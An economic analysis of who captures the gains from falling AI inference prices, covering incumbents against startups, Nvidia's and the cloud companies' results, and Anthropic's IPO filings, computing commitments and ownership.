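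The incumbent can match any price down to 0.8, since the 2.0 is a sunk cost. An entrant that hasn't built yet needs a price of at least 1.0. If the old data centres could serve everyone at that price, the price would settle somewhere between 0.8 and 1.0 and no entrant would build, so the incumbent's sunk costs would protect it from competition. Demand for AI has grown too fast for the old data centres to serve everyone. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. But when the incumbent needs more capacity, it can buy the same new chips as the entrant.

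An entrant also has to allow for its own chips getting old. Suppose a data centre makes one unit a year for three years and breaks even, ignoring interest, if the price stays at 1.0. If the owner expects the price to fall by 0.2 each year, it needs 1.2 in the first year, followed by 1.0 and 0.8. Investors in new chips who expect rapid progress therefore demand their money back sooner, which slows entry.

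The example also makes old chips look worse than most really are, because chips account for only a small part of the fall in prices. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, and it hardly grew until mid-2024. If the cost of a given answer falls 13-fold in a year, better models and software must account for most of the remaining factor of almost nine. An incumbent can run those on the chips it already has. If a new model needs a tenth of the computing, the old data centre's running cost falls from 0.8 to 0.08 per unit while the new one's full cost falls from 1.0 to 0.10, so the old one stays open.

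Running costs are also a smaller share of the total than in the example. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre as $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over five years, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year, so running costs are about 11 percent of the total. The price could fall by almost nine-tenths before the owner had a reason to shut down.

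One exception arises when a site cannot get more electricity. Suppose its supply can run either old chips that make 100 units or new chips that make 200, and a shortage has raised the price to 1.5 per unit. The old chips earn 70 after running costs. The new ones earn 220 after running costs, or 100 after also paying for the chips, so the owner scraps the old chips early. The gain still goes to the firm that already has the site and its power supply.

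### Debts and contracts

Old costs do hurt an incumbent if it still owes the money. Suppose it borrowed half of the 2.0 it paid for the old data centre. At a price of 1.0, the data centre yields 0.2 towards a debt of 1.0. Lenders who seized the data centre would keep it running, so it would still compete with the entrant, but its former owner might be bankrupt.

Debt can also stop a firm from buying new chips. Say the incumbent could invest 0.6 in them and earn 0.7. If its existing lenders are owed 0.8 more than it can repay and have first claim on whatever it earns, nobody will lend it the 0.6. Economists call this problem debt overhang. A startup without debts can raise the money, which makes this the clearest case in which an entrant benefits from having no history.

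Cheaper inference matters less for companies with another source of cash. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, forcing them to borrow or use savings. Most of them still have very profitable older businesses. A specialist that borrowed to buy chips and has nothing else to sell would be in more danger.

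Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer pays for an agreed amount whether or not it uses it. Model developers such as Anthropic have made large commitments to buy computing power. If a developer agreed to pay 2.5 a unit for five years and the market price fell to 1.0, it would pay 1.5 a unit more than a competitor that signed later. It would still match the competitor's price, because using a unit it must pay for anyway costs nothing extra. But it would have to find the money every month and could run out, whereas a firm that bought its chips with cash has already taken its loss. If the market price rose instead, the contract would save the developer money.

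A contract that charges a developer 2.5 per unit, and only for the units it uses, would directly affect the developer's prices. The developer would lose 1.5 on each extra sale at 1.0, so it would have to leave the contract, renegotiate it or lose the customers.

### Staff and older products

Suppose two software companies, a startup and an incumbent, each sell an AI assistant that costs $20 a month per customer to run. The price of inference then falls tenfold.

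| Monthly cost per customer | Incumbent, before | Incumbent, after | Startup, before | Startup, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $20 | $2 | $20 | $2 |
| Staff, offices and older systems | $25 | $25 | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $45 | $27 | $30 | $12 |

The startup's cost advantage is $15 a month both before and after inference gets cheaper, so a customer who would not switch to save that amount in 2024 has no better reason to do so now. Cheap inference may seem to favour the startup because its costs fall by 60 percent, while the incumbent's fall by 40 percent.

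The incumbent may not have to charge $15 more, because it may be able to ignore or cut some of its other costs. Perhaps $9 of the $15 goes on maintaining an older program that it would maintain anyway. The incumbent can ignore that $9 when it prices the assistant, because selling the assistant doesn't add to it. If the remaining $6 pays for staff whose jobs AI can do, the incumbent can cut that cost, though it may take a year or more. Only costs it can't avoid, such as a pension or a long lease on an office that the new product needs, force it to keep charging more.

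The cost of maintaining the older program becomes dangerous to the incumbent if customers leave. A cost of $9 million a month is $9 each for a million customers, but $18 each if half of them go. The incumbent can still match the startup's price for the assistant, but it may run out of money doing so.

Cheaper inference does change the cost gap between firms when they use different amounts of it. An incumbent might spend $30 on staff time per customer each month to provide an accounting service. A startup that has AI do most of the work might spend $40 on inference and $5 on staff time, and at $45 it can't compete. If the price of inference falls tenfold, the startup's cost drops to $9, and it can undercut the incumbent by up to $21.

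The incumbent can copy the method, but it has to retrain or dismiss its staff and rebuild its systems. If customers would pay less for the new service, the replacement effect also gives it a reason to wait. If the incumbent needs 18 months, and by then the startup has 10,000 customers paying just under $30, the startup earns at most about $3.8 million in the meantime. The startup captures this value because the incumbent is slow, and stops when the incumbent catches up.

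### The margins shareholders expect

An expected profit margin can stop a company from matching a startup's price, even though the margin isn't a cost. Suppose a software firm charges $100 for its main product and keeps $80 after the direct costs of serving the customer, a gross margin of 80 percent. Adding an AI assistant at $40 with $20 of inference would bring in another $20 of gross profit but reduce the overall margin to 71 percent. Managers whose investors watch the margin may leave the assistant to startups, which often accept lower margins.

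If the cost of inference falls to $2, each $40 sale of the assistant earns $38 and the overall margin rises to 84 percent. An incumbent that was worried about its margins now has a strong reason to enter, so cheap inference removes one of the main protections that early AI startups had.

The incumbent's margin can still be an obstacle if the startup also forces down the price of the main product. An incumbent that cuts its price from $100 to $60 to keep its customers loses $40 of profit on each one, including those who would have stayed anyway. The obstacle is the replacement effect, not any cost the incumbent has already paid.

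### Who keeps the saving

When a saving reaches every seller, competition tends to pass it on, so customers of the two assistants get the whole $18. A firm with no close competitor can keep more. If it sells 100 − P units at price P and each unit costs it c, its most profitable price is (100 + c)/2. When c falls from 20 to 2, that price falls from 60 to 51, so customers get half the saving.

A startup generally has to change models to benefit from cheaper inference, because suppliers seldom cut the price of a model after releasing it. Zhang and colleagues found that the list price of a closed model version on OpenRouter changed in only 4.8 percent of months. Zhu found that half of the fall in the price of a given ability happened in two months, February and September 2025, when developers released new models.

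This gives startups a small advantage, because they usually have fewer programs to test than a bank does. If a startup moves to the cheapest suitable model and its older competitor stays a year behind, the competitor might pay 13 times as much for the same performance. But if the competitor spends $2 a month per customer on inference, the startup saves only about $1.85. The advantage of moving quickly shrinks as inference gets cheaper, unless the firm uses far more of it.

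Large customers may pay less than startups, since they can negotiate discounts that do not appear in Zhu's list prices. Other discounts are open to everyone. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, and a fortieth of the ordinary input price for stored text.

The largest cost gap is between a startup and a competitor that owns its model. If running a model costs $2 per million tokens and its developer sells them at $5, the developer's own application has a cost advantage of $3 per million tokens over a startup's. If both figures fall tenfold, the advantage shrinks to 30 cents. This is perhaps the best argument that cheaper inference helps startups compete with the largest companies, provided that the startup does not also use ten times as many tokens.

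Competition between suppliers determines how much of their cost savings they pass on to customers. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in startups that benefit from cheap inference, says open-weight models reduced profit margins and prices because many companies can run them. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins explained the fall in prices.

### Prices below cost

Some AI is cheap because investors are paying for it. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* compared AI subscriptions to early Uber rides, which venture capital subsidised, and reported that OpenAI expected to use up $14 billion of cash in 2026. It predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to raise prices to satisfy the stock market.

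Small customers get the lowest prices. Willison used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI on plans that cost him $100 each, and the companies no longer offered such plans to large firms like Uber. Ten startup engineers with the same usage would pay $2,000 a month instead of $20,000 at list prices, saving the startup $216,000 a year. The suppliers lose less than the startup saves, because list prices include a profit. If $5 of tokens costs $2 to produce, Willison's $1,000 costs $400, so each supplier loses $300 a month on him. They probably make money on people who use the plan less.

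The same subsidised plans that help startups use AI can ruin startups that resell it, such as those selling programming tools. A startup that pays list prices would have to spend $1,000 on tokens to offer what the model developer includes in a $100 plan, which competition lawyers call a margin squeeze.

It's unclear how long the subsidies will last. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that suppliers with spare capacity have been selling inference for less than it costs them to run, to win customers, and that prices could rise once the spare capacity is gone. Axios predicted a price rise, but it has not happened at the top of the market, where Anthropic cut the price of its best public model by a fifth in the same year it filed to sell shares. Axios also reported that Anthropic's margins went from −94 percent in 2024 to about 40 percent in 2025, so lower costs can end the subsidies without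 higher prices.

If inference prices did rise, the firms that use the most inference would suffer most. The accounting startup could easily bear a doubling, which would raise its cost from $9 to $13. It would lose its cost advantage over the incumbent if inference became 6.25 times as expensive.

### Whether cheap inference brings in more startups

Cheap inference lets people try out ideas that would have cost too much a few years ago, but a firm also has to pay for programmers, sales staff and advertising before it earns anything. A standard model of competition separates the two. Identical firms choose how much to sell, and the price is 100 minus the total amount sold. If there are n firms and each unit costs c, each firm earns

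((100 − c) / (n + 1))²

before paying the cost of entry. Firms keep entering until one more could not recover that cost.

| Cost per unit | Cost of entry | Firms that enter | Price | Profit per firm after the cost of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 7 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 8 | about 13 | about 19 |
| 2 | 25 | 18 | about 7 | about 2 |

Reducing the unit cost by nine-tenths makes room for only one more firm. Also reducing the cost of entry by three-quarters makes room for ten more, so programming tools that let a few people build a product may increase the number of startups more than cheap inference does. Customers gain in both cases, and with 18 firms hardly any profit is left.

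Entry has become more expensive for firms that want to develop leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training them has been growing 3.5-fold a year. Venture capital is also concentrated. According to Axios, AI startups received 90 percent of it in February 2026, with 74 percent going to OpenAI and Anthropic and 16 percent to all other AI startups. A single month may be unrepresentative, particularly when two companies are raising enormous sums.

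### How late entrants overtake

A startup might gain more by surpassing an older firm's product than by undercutting its price. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model, each innovation improves on the best existing product, and the innovator takes the market until the next innovation arrives. Anyone can build on the latest product, so an outsider can take the lead without catching up first. The leader does no research because a better product would only replace its own profits, so every new leader is an entrant.

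In later versions of the model by Aghion and others, a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can overtake. A leader can then stay ahead by continuing to invest, and has good reason to if a rival is close. The 1992 model fits a market better the more a latecomer can learn from the leader without repeating its work. Published research and distillation bring AI closer to that model.

In 1993, Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon gave a different reason for overtaking, using a model of countries. Suppose long experience lets workers in the leading country produce 10 units an hour with an old method, while workers in a poorer country produce 5, and both earn what they produce. A new method yields only 7 units an hour at first. Firms in the leading country can't pay wages of 10 out of 7, so they keep the old method. Firms in the poorer country adopt the new one, and with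 practice their workers eventually produce 20. The leading country falls behind, although every firm made a sensible choice at the start.

This is the closest thing to a formal argument that high costs doom incumbents. It applies only if the new method starts out worse than the leader's old one and the leader's experience is of little use in it. A law firm with highly paid staff and a mediocre AI tool might meet both conditions. A model developer fits them less well, because much of what it learns from one model carries over to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model version loses 96 percent of its revenue share in a year, while the ability that a developer brings to its next versions loses only 40 to 50 percent of its value.

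Data from OpenRouter show that customers leave quickly when something better appears. A leading model version's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks, and newer versions from other developers take about four-fifths of what it loses. Price cuts by competitors account for almost none of the loss. The share halves in nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, and it doesn't fall at all in translation. But OpenRouter customers are unusually willing to switch, and the rivals that overtake a model are often established developers. The ten best-selling versions took 88 percent of revenue in a typical week.

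The older firm can also reduce the cost itself. OpenAI released both the model that cost 30 cents a question and the one that matched it for four hundredths of a cent. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because those developers are both improving their models and reducing the cost of running them at any given level of performance.

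### When the argument holds

Cheaper inference favours a startup when its method uses much more inference than the older firm's and the older firm can't adopt the method soon. An accounting practice that sells hours of staff time is therefore a better target than a software company that already rents the same model. The older firm's past spending matters only if the firm still owes money for it or has contracts that tie it to old prices per unit.

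The startup also has to buy inference on terms close to its competitors', including any that own a model, and customers have to be willing to switch. Finally, it needs some protection from other startups. If a second firm copies the accounting service at the same cost of $9, the two will compete until the price is close to $9, and customers will get nearly all of the $21 the startup had hoped to share with them.

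## Chips, clouds and AI developers: who holds the gains so far

Customers may end up with most of the savings an accounting startup produces, but some firms further up the supply chain have kept large gains. Their financial statements are the best record of who has benefited so far. Profit and cash are more useful measures than revenue, because the same dollar is counted as revenue at several layers.

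### Chips

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. It kept 74.8 percent of that after the direct cost of its products, which is mainly what it pays manufacturers. Research, sales and administration cost another $9.2 billion, leaving an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67 percent of sales. Its net profit for the quarter was $65.3 billion, more than Anthropic's total revenue from its founding to the end of September 2026, which was less than $40 billion.

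Nvidia is an incumbent in chips, and for now it controls the scarcest input AI developers need. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia sold to data centres, about 70 percent more than a year earlier. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. The smaller clouds, which include entrants such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are gaining ground on the big three, but Nvidia has already taken its margin on the hardware they use.

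Nvidia also collects its profit before anyone knows whether the chips will pay for themselves. When it sells $100 billion of chips, it records about $75 billion of gross profit in that quarter. The buyer records no expense at first, then spreads the cost over the five or six years it expects to use the chips. While purchases are growing fast, both chipmakers and clouds can report high profits, but the clouds' profits might look worse when measured over the whole life of the chips.

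Nvidia also shows some signs of risk. It has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion, and would be stuck with much of that if demand fell. It expects its gross margin to slip to 71 or 72 percent in the next quarter. But it still returned $28.1 billion to shareholders last quarter.

### Clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out computing power, while Meta builds data centres mostly for its own use. These figures from the four companies' accounts cover each whole business in 2025, the last full calendar year, and are rounded to the nearest billion.

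| | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $140 billion | $128 billion | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | $160 billion | $83 billion | $77 billion |
| Alphabet | $165 billion | $91 billion | $73 billion |
| Meta | $116 billion | $72 billion | $44 billion |

Microsoft's spending would be higher if it included equipment acquired on long leases. In 2026 the companies spent much faster, and Epoch AI projected in June that they and Oracle would soon be spending more than their operations brought in. So the cloud companies have large profits but less and less spare cash.

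It is hard to tell how much of this comes from AI, because the companies choose what to count. Microsoft said its AI business was bringing in $13 billion a year in January 2025 and $37 billion a year in April 2026. Amazon put its cloud division's AI revenue at more than $15 billion a year in early 2026. Some of that revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay partly with money the cloud companies invested in them.

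The accounts do report cloud computing as a whole separately. In 2025, Amazon's cloud division earned an operating profit of $45.6 billion on revenue of $128.7 billion, a 35% margin, and Google's earned $13.9 billion on $58.7 billion, a 24% margin. Both are good businesses, but much less profitable than Nvidia's. Meta has no comparable division and expects to recover its spending mainly through better advertising, where AI's contribution is as hard to isolate as it was in the 2010s.

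Cloud companies' net profits are a worse guide than usual to who is gaining from AI because they now include gains on shares in AI developers. Amazon's accounts for January to September 2026 include $62.9 billion in gains on its stakes in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake. These gains come from the entrants' success, so they do not show that incumbents are beating entrants.

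### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI does not publish full accounts. According to press reports, it had revenue of $4.3 billion and an operating loss of $7.8 billion in the first half of 2025, a loss of about $1.80 for each dollar of revenue. Revenue for the full year was about $13 billion, and in March 2026 the company said it was taking in $2 billion a month. Axios reported that it still expected to use up $14 billion of cash in 2026.

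Google has a strong position in models, but its accounts barely show it because it doesn't report Gemini's revenue or costs separately. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile of the company, says that the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026 and that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users the same month. ChatGPT is therefore still ahead, since monthly figures include people who don't use the app every week. Google trains and runs its models on chips of its own design, so it avoids paying much of Nvidia's margin. It also earns money when a business customer chooses Claude over Gemini, because it rents computing to Anthropic and is one of its largest shareholders.

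### What Anthropic's accounts contain

Anthropic is the one leading developer whose finances outsiders can examine closely. It filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. The quarterly figures below come from the filings, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and by Sacra. The split of computing costs between the first two quarters comes from Sacra's ratios.

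| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. If the short-notice computing had cost 20 percent less, Anthropic would have saved $1 billion and made a profit of about $0.4 billion. In this case, a shortage of computing power helped the firms that own it at the expense of a developer that rents it.

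Excluding the donations and pay in shares, Anthropic's margin was 15 percent in the third quarter, down from 19 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that lower prices on new model versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so the price cuts and discounts removed about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had.

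Press reports often give a much larger number for Anthropic's sales, its run-rate revenue. This is a short period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so a firm that takes in $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned before. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's run rate as $1 billion in December 2024, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026. Yet the company booked only $4.6 billion in 2025. If a run rate climbs by a steady percentage from A to B over a year, the revenue booked in that year is

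(B − A) / ln(B / A),

which for a rise from $1 billion to $9 billion comes to $3.6 billion. Anthropic did a little better because it grew fastest early in the year.

Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annual run rate was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, while the company booked about $35 billion in revenue in the twelve months to September. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is 19 times the first figure and 43 times the second. Annual revenue will match the run rate only if customers keep buying at the latest pace, and 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, so it could fall if they use less.

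### What it costs to serve a customer

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic had first-half revenue of $16.28 billion, spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. The $9.7 billion can't all be computing and infrastructure, because Anthropic's total expense for those was $8.945 billion in the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Subtracting Sacra's third-quarter total from its nine-month total gives the same number. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including researchers' pay. If the $2.4 billion was all computing, about $6.5 billion of computing was left for research and everything else.

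Which costs to subtract makes an enormous difference to Anthropic's apparent success.

| Subtracted from first-half revenue | Amount | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving customers | $2.4 billion | 85% |
| All computing and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | 45% |
| All operating expenses | $17.0 billion | −4% |
| Everything, including revalued notes | $97.0 billion | −496% |

The 85 percent margin in the first row matches the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The margin shows only that Anthropic sells tokens for more than they cost to produce. It was much thinner a year earlier. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. The cost of serving customers rose 135 percent over the following year to $2.4 billion, so it must have been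 about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. That was 88 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with 15 cents in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has evidently kept a good part of the fall in inference costs, although some of the improvement may come from making fuller use of chips it was already renting.

The 85 percent figure overstates value capture. Open-weight models match the best closed ones within a few months, so a developer that stopped doing research would soon have to cut its prices. Research is therefore closer to a running cost than a one-off investment, and the 45 percent margin is the fairer starting point, though staff and sales costs still have to be subtracted from it.

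Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, of which $94 billion came from the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon lent $6.2 billion through notes that convert into 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 a share. At $83 a share, the notes are worth $152.8 billion, nearly 25 times the loan, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss to Anthropic. The company pays no cash, but the other shareholders bear the loss because their stake shrinks, and much of what they lose goes to Amazon.

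Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half and $131 billion still on hand out of $141 billion raised. Cash flow is a reasonable test of whether a company can survive, but it leaves out pay in shares, which costs shareholders just as cash pay would.

### Promises to buy computing power

By November 2, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Lower totals in the press come from the October filing and count fewer contracts. Cloud purchases alone were at least $475 billion at that point, and with chip leases the total was as much as $750 billion.

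| Supplier | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, for leased chips | about $125.2 billion | Five years |
| Google | at least about $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | at least $47.2 billion | To June 2033 |

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay, but much of its revenue comes from customers who can use less, or leave, at short notice or none. At the end of September, all its customers together had contracted to pay it $13.8 billion in future revenue, about 1.5 percent of what it had promised its suppliers. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices in return for minimum spending over several years, which shifts some of the risk to them.

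Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before 2031, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's costs other than computing, donations and share-based pay came to about $4.5 billion in the third quarter, or $18 billion a year. Suppose those costs stay the same, Anthropic buys no computing beyond its commitments, and payments are spread evenly within each period. Including the money from its flotation and an unused credit line, it has about $264 billion to draw on.

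If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would run a shortfall of $20 billion in the first year and about $67 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. It would have roughly $28 billion left at the start of 2031, when its payments would drop. If revenue fell by half, the money would run out late in 2029. Anthropic could therefore probably withstand a pause in growth, but a lasting fall in prices or a loss of customers would put it in real danger unless it could rent its spare capacity to somebody else.

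Existing customers have so far increased their spending, to about nine times what it was a year before. But the five largest customers accounted for a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, and large buyers can usually test a rival's model most easily.

The suppliers also carry some of this risk. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose at least part of its $110 billion of rent and most of the value of its Anthropic shares, possibly just as other AI customers were cutting back.

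### Who owns the entrants

Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Instead, it and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion at $83, for $93.5 billion. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares at the same price to seven of its suppliers: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on November 19.

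The final prospectus puts Amazon's holding after the flotation at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent. Amazon's would rise to 23.6 percent if it converted all its remaining notes, but it can't do that yet because the notes convert only while it owns no more than 12 percent. The underwriters then bought extra shares under an option, which reduced Amazon's and Google's actual holdings by about a tenth of a point each.

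How much of Anthropic incumbents own depends on which shares are counted, and reported valuations differ so much for the same reason. The counts below come from the final prospectus, before the underwriters' option added about 1 percent. The last column includes Amazon, Google and the six other suppliers, and its last two rows also include Amazon's remaining notes.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 | Share price that makes it $2 trillion | Incumbents' part |
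|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in issue, except those in Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | 12.4 billion | $1.03 trillion | $162 | 32% |
| All shares in issue | 13.2 billion | $1.10 trillion | $151 | 30% |
| The same, plus Amazon's remaining notes | 14.8 billion | $1.23 trillion | $135 | 37% |
| The same, plus staff options, unvested shares and other promises | 18.1 billion | $1.51 trillion | $110 | 30% |

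The $1.5 trillion valuation in headlines is based on the widest share count. A valuation of about $1.3 trillion matches the same count at $74 a share, the middle of Anthropic's initial price range. Even on that count, a valuation above $2 trillion would require a share price above $110, so it can't be based on the flotation price.

Incumbents own 30 to 37 percent of Anthropic on these counts. Their shares were worth $324 billion at the flotation price, or $452 billion including the notes. These figures are minimums because they leave out smaller holders such as Salesforce.

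Investors had put in $141 billion before the flotation and added about $105 billion in it. Subtracting both sums from the value of the 14.8 billion shares leaves a gain of about $980 billion. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion. Their holdings, including the notes, are worth about $385 billion more than they invested, so these two incumbents have made nearly 40% of the paper gain on the most valuable entrant in AI. Counting staff options and other promised shares lowers their portion to about 30%. The options and promised shares are worth about $280 billion, nearly as much as Amazon's whole claim, and most economists would class the employees' part as pay rather than profit.

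The suppliers that share in Anthropic's gains do not control the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they hold non-voting shares, while Anthropic's seven founders together hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust chooses most of the directors. So Amazon can profit from Anthropic's success but can't order it to stop competing with Amazon's own models.

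Incumbents own a similar share of OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27 percent after OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025, a stake the companies then valued at about $135 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI completed a sale of $122 billion of new shares at a valuation of $852 billion. If nothing else diluted Microsoft's stake, it still held about 23 percent, worth $197 billion, after investing roughly $13 billion. Amazon and Nvidia agreed to supply up to $50 billion and $30 billion of the new money. If they supply the full amounts, the three companies would together own about a third of OpenAI, and Amazon would hold shares in both of the leading entrants.

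### Fees and revenue shares

Shares in an entrant pay off only if it becomes valuable, but several incumbents have also arranged to be paid from the entrant's sales. OpenAI gives Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20 percent. In April 2026 the two companies agreed to cap these payments and end them in 2030. At $2 billion of revenue a month, 20 percent is $4.8 billion a year, which OpenAI owes even while it makes a loss. In October 2025 OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

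Anthropic pays fees when customers buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts. Lichtenberg reports that these sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, and that fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year. The sales probably came to between $7 billion and $8 billion in those six months. If the fees relate only to these sales, the cloud companies kept at least a third of the money. The fees may also cover other sales, in which case the share would be lower.

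Either way, the fees are a large cost that the 85 percent margin leaves out. A rise of $2.7 billion is more than the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent on serving customers, so most or all of the fees must be recorded elsewhere in its accounts. Subtracting both the fees and the serving costs leaves a margin of at most 69 percent.

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received equity, rights to a share of revenue, and varying consultation or exclusivity rights, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. They worried that such deals could make it harder for other firms to get computing power and skilled engineers, raise the cost of changing clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive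 information about developers. Two of the five commissioners objected to the discussion of possible harms, calling it speculative.

Anthropic's prospectus supports the worry about information. The company writes that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", that they can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and that they may put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's. The worry that a developer would be tied to one cloud looks weaker now, because Anthropic has large contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology in the April 2026 revision.

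Incumbents can also buy an entrant outright. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had agreed to acquire Hugging Face, where most open-weight developers publish their models.

### What users have gained

In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated users' gains by offering Americans various sums to give up generative AI for a month. The average user wanted $98. Over twelve months and about 82 million adult users, that comes to a consumer surplus of about $97 billion for 2024. The main sellers' American revenue from generative AI that year was about $7 billion, so users kept roughly 93 percent of the combined total. Most of the sellers were losing money, so they gained less than the remaining 7 percent suggests. Stanford University's AI Index put the surplus at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

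The averages depend on people answering accurately about a product they have had for only a few years, and a few heavy users can pull them up. Giving up all generative AI is also a bigger sacrifice than giving up one chatbot, so the surplus comes from the technology as a whole, not from any one seller's product. But the estimate leaves out everyone outside the United States and all gains to businesses, which are Anthropic's main customers, so the true total is probably higher.

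These gains look small beside Nvidia's $125 billion of net profit in its last two quarters. Much of that profit did not come from users, however, so it does not necessarily contradict Nordhaus's finding that sellers keep very little. Suppose users pay $50 for AI in a year, all of which reaches the cloud companies, and the cloud companies spend $100 on chips that cost Nvidia $25 to make. Nvidia earns $75, but the sellers as a group are only $25 ahead, because the other $50 came from the cloud companies' shareholders, who hope to get it back from later users. If those users never pay enough, Nvidia will have captured that $50 from other incumbents rather than from AI's customers.

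The ranking of incumbents and entrants also depends on the measure. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year while Nvidia's doubled, but Nvidia added $59 billion of quarterly sales and Anthropic $16 billion. Incumbents are far ahead in profit, since Nvidia and the large clouds earn a great deal and the two leading entrants lose money on their full costs. Entrants lead in the market value of companies that mainly develop models. Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $2 trillion, based on Anthropic's flotation price and OpenAI's March valuation, and established firms own about a third of that. Customers come out ahead in the one estimate that includes what they would have been willing to pay, but that estimate covers only American consumers.

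## AI applications: startups against established software firms

Most businesses use AI through applications, and two kinds of firm sell them. Startups such as Cursor (programming), Harvey (legal work) and Sierra (customer service) rent models and build products around them. Incumbents, here meaning firms that already sold business software when ChatGPT appeared, add AI to programs their customers use every day. Salesforce does this with its sales and customer-service software, and Adobe with its design tools.

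| Firm | Yearly revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | about $4 billion (run rate, June 2026) | slightly above zero (April 2026) |
| Harvey | $190 million (run rate, end of 2025) | not published |
| Sierra | $100 million (run rate, November 2025) | not published |
| Salesforce | $41.5 billion (year to January 2026) | about 78% |
| Adobe | $23.8 billion (year to November 2025) | about 89% |

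Salesforce therefore had about $32 billion a year left after the direct cost of serving its customers, and Cursor had almost nothing.

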